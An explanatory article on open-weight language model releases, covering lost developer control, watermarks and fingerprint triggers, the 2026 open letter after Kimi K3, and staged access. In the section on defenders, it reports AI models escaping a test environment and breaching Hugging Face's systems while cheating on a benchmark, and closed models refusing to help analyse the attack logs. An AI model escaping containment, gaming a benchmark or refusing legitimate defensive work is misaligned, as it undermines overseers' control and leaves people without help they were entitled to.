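# Open-weight language model releases: lasting provenance marks, monitoring and control after release

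## What a developer gives up when it releases a model's weights

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training adjusts its weights, a very large set of numbers that store what the model has learned and determine how it responds to any input. The developer that trained the model can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send requests to the model, or it can publish the weights as files. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. Examples are DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models, Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

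A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of its control over the model. Anyone who has the files can run the model without telling anyone, change it and pass it on, and nobody can recall the copies, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about what developers should do in response. One camp wants developers to release weights and claim no control over later use. Another wants released weights to carry a lasting mark that lets people trace a text or a derived model back to its origin. A third would widen access in steps and release the weights last, or not at all.

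### What people do with the files

Released weights are ordinary files except for their size. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on Hugging Face, the best-known hosting platform for models. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives their size as 2.8 trillion numbers in 1.56 terabytes. A downstream developer is anyone who adapts, hosts or builds on such files. Three kinds of change to the weights are very common.

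Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, such as legal documents or text in a language the original developer neglected. It costs far less than the first training. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. Quantization stores each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Kimi K3's files average about four and a half bits per weight, whereas training commonly uses sixteen.

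All of this is routine and most of it is harmless, but the same techniques also remove safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to stop them from refusing requests.

Many people call open-weight models open source, though most do not qualify. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its definition requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must also let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source programme offices, list OLMo and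 Pythia as models that meet the definition, and Llama, Mixtral and Granite as models that do not. The difference matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, but much less for control. The weights alone are enough to run and alter a model, so a developer that withholds its data and code has no more practical control over later use than one that publishes everything.

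### The release gradient

Between a secret model and a fully open one lie several arrangements. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, put them in order:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the model.
2. Gradual or staged release: the developer widens access over time.
3. Hosted access: people use the model through a website or an app.
4. Access through an API, an interface to which other programs send requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model this way.
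5. Downloadable: the weights are public, but other parts, such as the training data, may not be.
6. Fully open: the weights, data, code and documentation are all public.

Chat websites and APIs both count as hosted access in the broad sense, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. Staged release is more a path through the levels than a level itself, and Bengio and colleagues leave it out of their own seven-level version of the list.

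Solaiman describes a gradual trade-off in which more open releases spread power and let outsiders audit a system, while more closed ones make risks easier to control but concentrate power in a few rich organisations. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that control drops abruptly when the weights become public. A developer that has kept its weights private can update its filters, cut off a customer or shut the system down, but once it releases them it can do none of these things to the copies that other people hold.

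A developer can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes but cannot take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight releases. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues record as having more than three million downloads a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected model but could not have deleted the copies people had already downloaded.

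Weights can also leak before a developer plans to release them. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

Publishing a model's weights does not let everyone use it, however. *Beyond Release* (2025), a later paper on the same gradient, distinguishes release from access, which also depends on resources and skill. It names resourcing, usability and utility as the three axes of access. Few people own a machine that can hold 1.56 terabytes of weights in memory, so most users of the largest open-weight models probably depend on a company's servers, though not necessarily the developer's.

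### Four things that "monitoring" can mean

Arguments about monitoring released models often run together activities that need different tools.

The most familiar loss is the ability to monitor use. Under hosted access, every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can require accounts, keep logs and look for patterns of abuse. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three places where a model may run once its weights are released: a user's own hardware, general cloud servers that the user rents, and hosting services that offer particular models. By default, the developer can't see use in any of them. Hosting services know which models their customers use, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them, but it would still have no view of use on people's own hardware.

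Someone who wants to know where a text came from can look for a content watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in generated text, or use a classifier, a second model that learns to tell machine text from human text. OpenAI's classifier for GPT-2, an early language model, detected about 95% of the largest version's output, which OpenAI judged too low for use without other evidence. OpenAI published that model's weights partly to help others detect its output. But open weights also make watermarking harder, because a watermark that depends on the software around the model disappears when a user runs the weights with different software. Researchers have therefore tried to put the pattern into the weights themselves.

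A third activity is tracing derived models, which means finding out whether one model descends from another by fine-tuning, merging or distillation (training a new model to imitate an old one). The developer may have planted a model fingerprint, a property that lets it recognise its model or a derivative. Without a fingerprint, an investigator can run a heritage test, which looks for statistical evidence that two models share an origin.

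Finally, researchers and governments may want to study the population of models to learn which families people build on, how fast a flawed model spreads and how many derivatives lack safeguards. This requires no surveillance of individual users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposes that the companies that host models publish periodic reports on downloads, queries and users, because developers of open models cannot easily count these themselves. Casper and colleagues estimate that, with current methods, mapping the complete family tree of models on a platform such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models.

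Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. A watermark may show that a text came from a certain model without revealing who ran it. A fingerprint may expose a company that passes off someone else's model as its own but be useless against an anonymous spammer. A download count doesn't show what people did with the files or how often they copied them afterwards.

### Four powers, and which of them survive

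What a developer can find out is also distinct from what it can do. A developer has four powers over a model it hosts, and releasing the weights affects them differently.

| Power | Under hosted access | After release of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Observe: see who uses the model and for what | Yes, through accounts and logs | No, except where a hosting service shares what it sees |
| Identify: recognise the model's texts and derivatives | Yes for its texts, through logs or watermarks | Possibly, if a mark or test withstands changes to the weights |
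| Restrict: limit who may use the model and how | Yes, through filters, rate limits and blocked accounts | Mostly on paper, through the licence |
| Withdraw: end use, or replace a faulty version | Yes, for all users at once | No; the developer can only stop its own distribution and ask others to do the same |

The middle column makes hosted access look somewhat better than it is. Customers share passwords, attackers write prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and a provider that sees a request may still know little about how the customer will use the answer. But a developer that hosts its model can act on a problem when it discovers one.

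After release, a developer's power to restrict how a model is used rests on legal claims. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which govern the company's open-weight models before Gemma 4, are unusually broad. Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" where it reasonably believes that someone is breaking the terms, and a user whose agreement it terminates must delete every copy. These terms have some force against a company that sells access to Gemma online, because Google can find the company and sue it. They have very little force against a person with the files on a private computer, because Google receives no information from the weights about how they are used. Solaiman notes more generally that licences are hard to enforce when nobody can fully monitor use. A developer that can no longer observe how its model is used is therefore also less able to restrict that use.

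A developer keeps only a weak ability to withdraw a model after releasing its weights. Hosting platforms can delete the model at the developer's request, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but determined ones find another copy. The developer might still build a means of identification into the weights before release, which is why much of the technical dispute is about provenance marks.

Aside from the safety risks, the developer loses the logs and feedback that companies use to improve the models they host, as Kapoor and colleagues note.

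### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

Developers have alternated between withholding and publishing weights. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest version, citing fears of fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released larger versions over nine months and published the full 1.5 billion weights in November, after finding what *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) calls "minimal evidence of misuse". Large companies then kept most of their stronger language models closed. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA only to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later a download link appeared on the message board 4chan and spread across the internet, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta responded with takedown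 requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta and Google later published weights for general download under restrictive licences of their own. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI published gpt-oss that August, its first open weights since GPT-2. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, eleven days after offering it as a hosted product. By 2026 Google had moved to a standard permissive licence, Apache 2.0, for its newest open model, a change that *Gemma 4* (2026) presents as sparing developers "prescriptive terms of service". Moonshot added a restriction instead. It had asked very large commercial users of Kimi K2 to display the model's name, but its licence for K3 restricts commercial hosting above $20 million in yearly revenue, according to the newsletter Roo.

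### What developers disclose

The best evidence on how many developers try to keep any of these powers is a survey of documentation by Casper and colleagues. Using Hugging Face's download figures as of 15 October 2025, they picked the ten organisations with the most downloads among those that had released general-purpose models that year, and chose each one's most downloaded model or family. The list includes Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Phi-4 and GLM-4.5. They then checked the technical reports and model cards for five kinds of safeguard and graded each by the length of the discussion, from no mention to a dedicated section or paper.

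| Safeguard | Models whose documentation mentions it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Removing harmful material from training data | 6 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Staged deployment | 0 |
| Provenance methods, such as watermarks and fingerprints | 0 |

A second group, of image and video generators that people often use for deepfakes, had the same two zeros at the bottom.

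Casper and colleagues stress that developers may have used techniques they do not mention. Developers may also not use the techniques at all, or may lack methods that work well enough to use. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, and the explanation probably differs from row to row. A developer that has planted a secret fingerprint has some reason not to disclose it, because an adversary who knows about it can look for it. A staged release is harder to hide, since outsiders notice when only some people have access to a model, although a developer can give a few testers early access without announcing it. The zero for staging is therefore somewhat better evidence of actual practice than the zero for provenance.

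Practice has also changed since October 2025. Z.AI's documentation for GLM-4.5 mentioned neither technique. For its later GLM-5.3, the company gave vetted security partners access first and published the weights last, as Tse and colleagues describe.

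## The case for releasing weights with no hold on later use

Some people want developers to publish weights with no monitoring, no power to withdraw the model and no conditions on its use. They accept that some users will do harm, but they think the alternative is worse, because whoever keeps control over a model also has power over everyone who depends on it. Few organisations defend this position without qualification. The closest thing to a joint statement of it is an open letter that American technology companies published in July 2026, during a dispute over a Chinese model.

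### Kimi K3 and the open letter

Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 as a hosted product on 16 July. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, at roughly 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. K3 was the largest open-weight model at the time, according to Feng's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (2026).

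By then parts of the Trump administration had revived proposals to restrict American use of Chinese models, after other officials had blocked those proposals the year before, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials also accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation. But the White House backed open-weight models while treating covert, industrial-scale distillation as theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

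The letter appeared on 24 July. The first copy, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 names, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Willison (2026) counted 235 names on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*. The next day Microsoft put the total at "more than 270", and its final list has 273 names, including all the original 25.

OpenAI did not sign the letter at first but did so within about a day, as TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported. Google signed the same weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Amazon, AMD, Intel and SpaceX also signed late. Anthropic never signed. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI did not sign either, and the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot, as Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call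 for open-weight AI models after Kimi*.

The signatories ask policymakers to widen access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They don't promise to release anything themselves, so OpenAI and Google could sign without publishing the weights of their best models. They also take no position on licences, so signing doesn't commit a company to giving up every claim over later use. Meta and Google have both released weights under restrictive terms.

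### Inspection and testing

The signatories argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". People who have the weights can test a model without the developer's permission and examine its internal workings. They can also keep testing the same version for as long as they like, whereas a hosted model may change from one week to the next.

A fuller version of this argument comes from the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024 with more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. The proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), treat openness as a route to safety. Their central idea is that safety depends on the whole system, including its filters, its tests and the setting in which people use it, at least as much as on the model.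 Many people outside the developer can therefore contribute to safety, provided they have access to the system's parts.

Their examples include Gemma Scope, a set of published tools that break the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 models into features that people can often interpret. Researchers can use such tools only on a model whose internals they can access. To compute standard accuracy measures for a safety classifier, evaluators need the probabilities behind its answers, which some hosted services don't supply. Existing content filters work mainly on English text in chatbots, and a community that needs something else can adapt an open tool without waiting for a company to take an interest.

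François and colleagues concede that openness also creates work for downstream developers, who must add safety tools that most hosted models already include. They limited their study mainly to accidental harms and misuse by people with little skill, and left attacks by skilled and motivated adversaries for separate discussion. The proceedings therefore make a good case that openness helps people find and fix ordinary faults, but they offer much less on the deliberate misuse that worries critics most.

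Outsiders can do some testing without public weights. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint evaluation of K3's cyber capabilities on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. Hosted access is often enough to study what a model does when prompted. Public weights matter more for research on why it behaves that way, and for researchers whose accounts a developer might close.

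### Privacy and independence from a supplier

An organisation that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to anyone. A hospital could summarise patients' records without passing them to the model's developer. François and colleagues also mention PAPILLON, a system in which a local open model rewrites a user's question before it goes to a closed one, so that private details aren't sent.

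Releasing weights also makes companies less dependent on suppliers. A company that builds its product on a hosted model depends on the supplier's prices and update decisions, but with a downloaded model it can keep the version it has tested. The letter's signatories add that organisations want to keep the knowledge and capabilities they build up over time, and will lose less of them if they can move between providers. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Michele Catasta of Replit, a coding company that signed the letter, as saying that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

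K3 is an imperfect example of both benefits. It is so large that most users will probably send their data to a hosting company. They can still change hosts and keep the same model, which a closed developer's customers usually can't do. But Moonshot's licence restricts large commercial hosts, which probably leaves users fewer hosts to choose from.

### Competition and the spread of power

The signatories expect open weights to lower prices by creating competition in chips, hosting and applications as well as in models. Many supporters care at least as much about the concentration of power. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, backed the letter on the ground that open source keeps power from concentrating. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading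 closed labs were "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and that they wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

Publishing weights gives far more people the power to use and adapt a model, but not the computing power to train the next one. Supporters of open release therefore still depend on a few rich developers choosing to publish.

Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, defends open weights by comparing them to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. He argues that if a generation of developers builds on Kimi or Qwen, those models will become the infrastructure for the next generation of digital tools, and that American restrictions would guarantee that the open ecosystem grows on foreign models. This is a good argument against a ban, but it also suggests that releasing a model can give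 a company great influence. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, would presumably shape the defaults of thousands of products. It would still have less influence than a hosted provider, because users could retrain the model to remove traits they disliked and Moonshot couldn't cut off their access.

### Defenders who need their own models

The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need "models with comparable capabilities" that they can adapt to their own systems. They gained an example that same month, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios reported that commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack logs because of security concerns, so it used open models that it could run itself.

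This is only one case, but it is direct evidence that a hosted model's safeguards can obstruct the victim of an attack. The developer of a closed model could reduce the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted version, but defenders would then depend on the developer to approve them in time.

The wider claim, that open models help defenders more than attackers, is much less certain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the opposite is at least as likely. François and colleagues draw on the history of computer security. They quote the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which describes a general consensus that publishing security tools does more good than harm. Part of the reason is that attackers tend to get the tools anyway. That reasoning holds for a small program that a competent attacker could write or steal, but it is weaker for a model that only a few companies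 can afford to train, because publication may be the only way most attackers would get the model.

K3 didn't settle the matter either. The British and American evaluators found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models. That makes it less dangerous in an attacker's hands, but also less useful to a defender facing someone with a better model.

### Control as a lever

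If a developer can switch off a model, a government can order the developer to do so. Forlini notes that the Trump administration effectively forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026. Anyone who had downloaded the weights would have kept a working model. Willison thinks the episode made the signatories' fear of a ban reasonable.

The same protection applies against other governments. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) says Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. China could stop Moonshot from publishing its next model, but it couldn't recall K3 because the weights are already released.

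The signatories make only part of this argument. They warn against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers" but don't discuss what a government might order those providers to do. The argument also has two weaknesses. A developer that can't obey an abusive order also can't obey a justified one, such as a court's order to withdraw a model that produces sexual images of children. Governments can also put pressure on a model's users. A source told Axios that procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure could make American companies drop Chinese models without a ban. Downloading the weights protects a private user fairly well, but a large company that cares about government contracts may still give up the model.

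### Commercial interests on both sides

Many signatories make money when open models spread. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and in March 2026 it announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years developing open-weight models, according to 吕. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI but also rents out computing power that customers use to run open models. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups, most of which can't afford to train a large model.

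Closed developers also have a financial interest. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and cheap open models threatened the prices they could charge. On the day the letter appeared, Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, wrote that the leading closed developers absent from it, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would gain most from a crackdown. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought it an idea for banning open-source models. The source did not say which labs, and Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban.

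OpenAI and Google soon signed too, which complicated this picture. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have feared government control over which models companies can offer, which would also threaten closed developers. An argument isn't wrong because of its supporters' motives, but these motives affect how much the 273 names count as evidence. A chip company would probably sign whether or not open weights make anyone safer. OpenAI's and Google's names are slightly stronger evidence because both sell mostly closed models, though they gave up little by signing.

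### Facts and judgements about power

Several premises in this case are empirical. Researchers can compare what they learn from a model's weights with what they learn through hosted access, and economists can measure what happens to prices after a release. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more is also a factual question, but it is harder to answer because attackers rarely report what they use.

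Evidence can't settle who ought to be able to switch off a model that millions of people use. Someone might accept that hosted models lead to fewer disasters and still refuse to let a handful of companies decide who may use them, while someone else might agree that open weights spread power but think this power is too dangerous to spread. The signatories object to concentration on both practical and moral grounds. They argue that relying on a few closed models is dangerous because it creates single points of failure, and that it distributes the gains from AI unfairly.

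### What defenders of open weights say about provenance marks

The signatories mention tracing once, when they list the "real and distinct risks" of open weights and concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They offer no specific remedy and don't mention watermarks or fingerprints. This omission doesn't mean they oppose such marks. Google signed the letter, and its DeepMind laboratory developed SynthID Text, a watermark for generated text.

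François and colleagues list SynthID Text among the tools for monitoring content safety and describe content provenance as one way to trace abuse. They also call traceability "closely aligned with the principles of openness and safety", but by this they mean records of the data, labour and components that go into a system. Such records document where a model came from but don't help anyone recognise its texts or derivatives later.

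The dispute over distillation showed why people might want a reliable test of origin. American officials said that Moonshot had copied Fable. A Moonshot executive credited K3's performance to an original architecture, and Masnick doubted the accusation because Fable 5 had been available so briefly. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's systems. The signatories want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful copying, and a court applying such a framework would need evidence that one model had been distilled from another.

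A supporter of unrestricted release could accept a mark that only identifies a model, because the mark doesn't stop anyone from running the files. Another supporter could object that the key holder might help a company or government find people to punish. The letter is compatible with either view.

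## The case for releasing weights that carry a lasting mark

Releasing marked weights is a compromise between unrestricted release and staged access. The developer publishes the weights for anyone to run and change, but first builds in a mark that lets people later recognise the model's texts or its derivatives. After release, the developer cannot refuse a user or withdraw the model. The case for this approach comes from technical papers on watermarks, research on the safety of open-weight models and a few policy proposals.

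### The argument

Supporters of marking accept that release ends usage monitoring, but point out that tracing doesn't require it. An investigator starts with something already in circulation, such as a social media post or a model on a hosting platform, and tries to find out where it came from, without learning what other people do with their copies. A mark in the weights also goes wherever the files go, whereas logs and account checks stay with the developer. Marking could therefore restore some accountability, though not the developer's power to refuse or withdraw access.

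Other ways of detecting machine text suit open weights less well. *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which the provider keeps a private log of everything its model generates and compares suspect texts with it, as a plagiarism checker would. Only a company that hosts the model can keep such a log. Classifiers need no log, but Knott and colleagues expect them to get worse as models write more like people.

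A lasting mark provides limited accountability, because connecting a marked text or model to a person takes other evidence, such as a platform's account records. A developer that publishes one set of files gives every user the same mark, whereas a hosted service could in principle put a different watermark in each customer's text. Tse and colleagues concede that people can defeat provenance methods with some effort, and claim only that these methods "raise the cost of anonymous misuse" and help with attribution afterwards. A removable mark still does some good if most people don't remove it.

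Casper and colleagues also want better tracing, but because researchers know too little about where open models end up. A model may pass through several organisations in different countries, each of which fine-tunes it or merges it with another model. If the final version has a fault, it is hard to tell who introduced it. They want tools that can identify a model and show how people have changed it since release. Researchers could then weigh the risks and benefits of release with better evidence. Hosting platforms currently struggle to remove models that break their rules, and these tools might make that easier.

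### Why the mark has to be in the weights

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and separate software called the sampler then picks one. Most text watermarks work in the sampler. A common design uses a secret key to choose a set of favoured tokens and makes them slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens in a text, and a large excess suggests that the text came from the marked system.

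Anyone who has the weights can replace the sampler, so Christ, Gunn and colleagues put the mark in the model itself (*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, 2024). They add a small random number to the score that the model's last layer gives each token, which makes some tokens permanently a little more likely and others less. The list of random numbers is the key. To test a text, the detector adds up the numbers for each distinct token in it. In unrelated text the positive and negative numbers roughly cancel out, while in marked text the total tends to be high. About 300 tokens, or a little over 200 English words, are enough, provided that the text isn't too predictable.

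Christ and colleagues prove that an attacker who is uncertain what high-quality text looks like can't remove the mark without damaging the model. Any such proof needs an assumption like this, because an attacker who knew enough could ignore the marked model and train a new one.

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) studied watermarking for open-weight models in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, partly because open models undermine the watermarks on closed ones. A spammer who wants to avoid a hosted service's watermark can switch to an unmarked open model of similar quality. As open models catch up, watermarking only the hosted ones will mainly identify text from people who have no reason to hide its source.

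Gloaguen and colleagues also think that spoofing, which means producing text that falsely carries a developer's watermark, matters less after release. Spoofing can embarrass a company whose hosted model would have refused to write the text. But anyone who has the weights can get around the model's safeguards and produce harmful text with a genuine mark, so there is little point in forging one. A mark on a harmful text is therefore no evidence that the developer approved of it, or was even careless.

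The choice of mark can closely determine who holds the key. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026), a more recent design, alters the weights of the final layer so that the favoured tokens vary with the meaning of the passage. The detector measures how much more likely a text is under the marked model than under the original. The developer has to keep the original layer secret, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and recover the mark. Bakshi and colleagues propose that the developer run detection as an online service, which would make the developer the key holder. The method can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public. Bakshi and colleagues have released marked versions of four popular open models, but these can serve only as demonstrations if the unmarked originals are still available.

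### Three aims that need different marks

People who favour marking want it for at least three purposes: to label machine text for the public, to enforce a developer's licence and to investigate harm. A mark that works well for one purpose can be useless for another.

| Aim | What someone has to test | Suitable mark | Suitable key holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label machine text | Any passage, from its words alone | A watermark in nearly all the model's output | A public service that anyone can query |
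| Enforce a licence | A product that answers prompts | A hidden trigger with a set response | The developer, subject to outside checks |
| Investigate harm | A text or a set of files that someone may have altered on purpose | A text watermark together with a mark or test for the weights | A body independent of both developer and suspect |

Knott and colleagues argue for public labelling. A teacher wants to know how closely a student has engaged with an essay, a content moderator wants to know whether a post belongs to a coordinated campaign, and a patient may want to know how carefully anyone has checked a doctor's written advice. They compare this with food, where consumers have no general right to know everything about what they eat, but particular needs justify specific labelling rules. They propose legally requiring developers to demonstrate a reliable detector before releasing a model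 to the public, and then to offer the detector free of charge. EU law now imposes its own marking duties, and in June 2026 the European Commission announced voluntary guidance on how to meet them (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

The proposal also covers open models. Knott and colleagues observe that most of these derive from a few well-known ones. If the original models carried working marks, and their licences required downstream developers to preserve them, many of those developers might comply. Knott and colleagues admit that small groups with bad intentions wouldn't comply.

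Licence enforcement needs a different kind of mark, one that a developer can check without access to the suspected model's weights. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mark Your LLM*, trained models to give a particular response whenever a prompt contains a secret trigger. A developer that suspects a company of selling its model under another name can send the trigger to the company's service and count the matches. If an unrelated model would give the response by accident 1% of the time, the probability of getting at least five matches from 20 prompts is about one in 730,000. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) also assumes that the owner can send prompts to a service but sees only the final text.

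A trigger can't show whether a text found online came from the model, since nobody put the trigger into the prompt that produced it. The trigger also has to stay secret, because a company that knew it could block it. The developer would naturally keep the secret, but it is also the party making the accusation, so a court would want some way to check the result. Developers may not always need to plant a mark. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, 2025) describes a method that looks for traces of the order of the original model's training data.

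Harm investigations are the hardest case because the person responsible has a strong reason to remove the mark, and the investigator can't rely entirely on the developer, which may not want to learn that its model was involved. The evidence may be a fraudulent message or a model modified to produce sexual images of children. A text watermark may help trace the message, but tracing the modified model requires a mark in the weights or a heritage test.

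Xu and colleagues found that a text watermark, which identifies text the model generated, could also reveal copied models if the developer collected enough output. But compared with the trigger, the watermark was weakened more by fine-tuning and did more damage to the model's performance. They concluded that neither method solves every problem.

### Whether a mark is a hold on the model

A supporter of unrestricted release can object that a mark is a form of control. Users download weights containing a hidden mark that someone else can detect. Everything they write with the model may carry that mark, including text written under a pseudonym, and they never agreed to it.

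The usual reply is that a mark identifies a model without restricting its use. It doesn't send data back to the developer or block prompts, so a person running a marked model on a private computer can do everything they could with an unmarked copy. A key holder who later recognises a text learns something about its origin but still can't control the model files.

I find no fault with this reply as a description of the mark, but much depends on what happens after a match.

 

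Some designs use marks solely to restrict use. *OML* (2024) describes a system in which the developer trains secret pairs of prompts and responses into a model before distributing it. Independent checkers regularly send the secret prompts to public services. If a service gives the matching response but has no record of authorisation, this counts as a licence violation and the operator loses its deposit. This makes unauthorised use expensive for anyone who offers the model publicly, although the mark doesn't stop the model from running.

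Identifying a model can also lead to a licence claim without any such machinery. In March 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor launched Composer 2 without saying that the model was built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company, which then confirmed the connection. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees with the discovery. Neither account mentions a planted mark.

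The discovery raised a question about the licence, which required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. In *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, cozypet argued that the clause was written for cases like this one. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Without that partnership, the discovery could have led to a legal claim.

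Labelling can restrict people too. In *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) recommend that social media companies flag machine-generated text, show it to fewer people when a user posts large amounts for profit, and remove groups of fake accounts that spread it. They also want search engines to withhold sites that publish a lot of it without disclosing it. Under such rules, a detector's result affects how many people see a text. Knott and colleagues acknowledge that a false positive can damage a writer's reputation and may infringe freedom of expression. They suggest that this freedom may protect a text less if the person who posted it had little part in writing it.

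It is important to distinguish machine-written text from text that a person wrote and a model tidied up. Knott and colleagues note that a hosting company can see the prompts and leave out the watermark when the human did much of the work. A developer who releases marked weights can't make that exception because they never see the prompts.

The distinction between identifying and restricting therefore holds best for a private user whom nobody is trying to find and for research that leads to no penalty, and is weakest for a company that sells access to a model under its own name. Some supporters of marking would accept this because they want licences to be enforceable, but they can't also tell users that a marked release leaves them as free as an unmarked one.

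### What the position has to satisfy

Support for marking can turn into support for closure if the marks don't work. In 2023 Knott and colleagues wanted developers of open models to supply detectors. A year later, many of the same people recommended regulation to prevent the release of new frontier models' weights, partly because users can modify or remove the code that supports detection. To remain a real alternative to closure, marked release has to meet several conditions:

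1. The developer plants the mark before anyone outside has an unmarked copy.
2. The mark survives ordinary changes to the weights. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, found that OpenStamp's detector still caught 85.6% to 94.8% of marked texts after quantization or moderate pruning (deleting some of the weights), but only 28.8% and 11.6% on two models after brief fine-tuning.
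3. The mark does little damage to the model's performance, since users could otherwise prefer an unmarked rival.
4. False positives are rare, and the key holder can say how rare. Bakshi and colleagues concede that OpenStamp's score has no single error rate that applies to all unmarked text, because typical scores vary with the source.
5. Someone other than the developer can check a match without learning enough to remove the mark.
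6. Enough capable models carry marks that people who want to avoid them can't easily switch.
7. Users know before they download the weights who holds the key and what may follow from a match, and the key holder can't add new penalties later.

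## The case for widening access in stages

Releasing a model's weights, even with provenance marks, ends the developer's power to refuse users or withdraw the model. Supporters of staged release want the developer to keep that power until there is enough evidence to justify giving it up. Most of them don't oppose open weights. The American company Thinking Machines Lab has published the weights of two language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and warns that without strong open models, AI expertise could become concentrated in a few laboratories. But it thinks releasing powerful models indiscriminately is unsafe, because it is unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Its rule, set out in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026), is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step.

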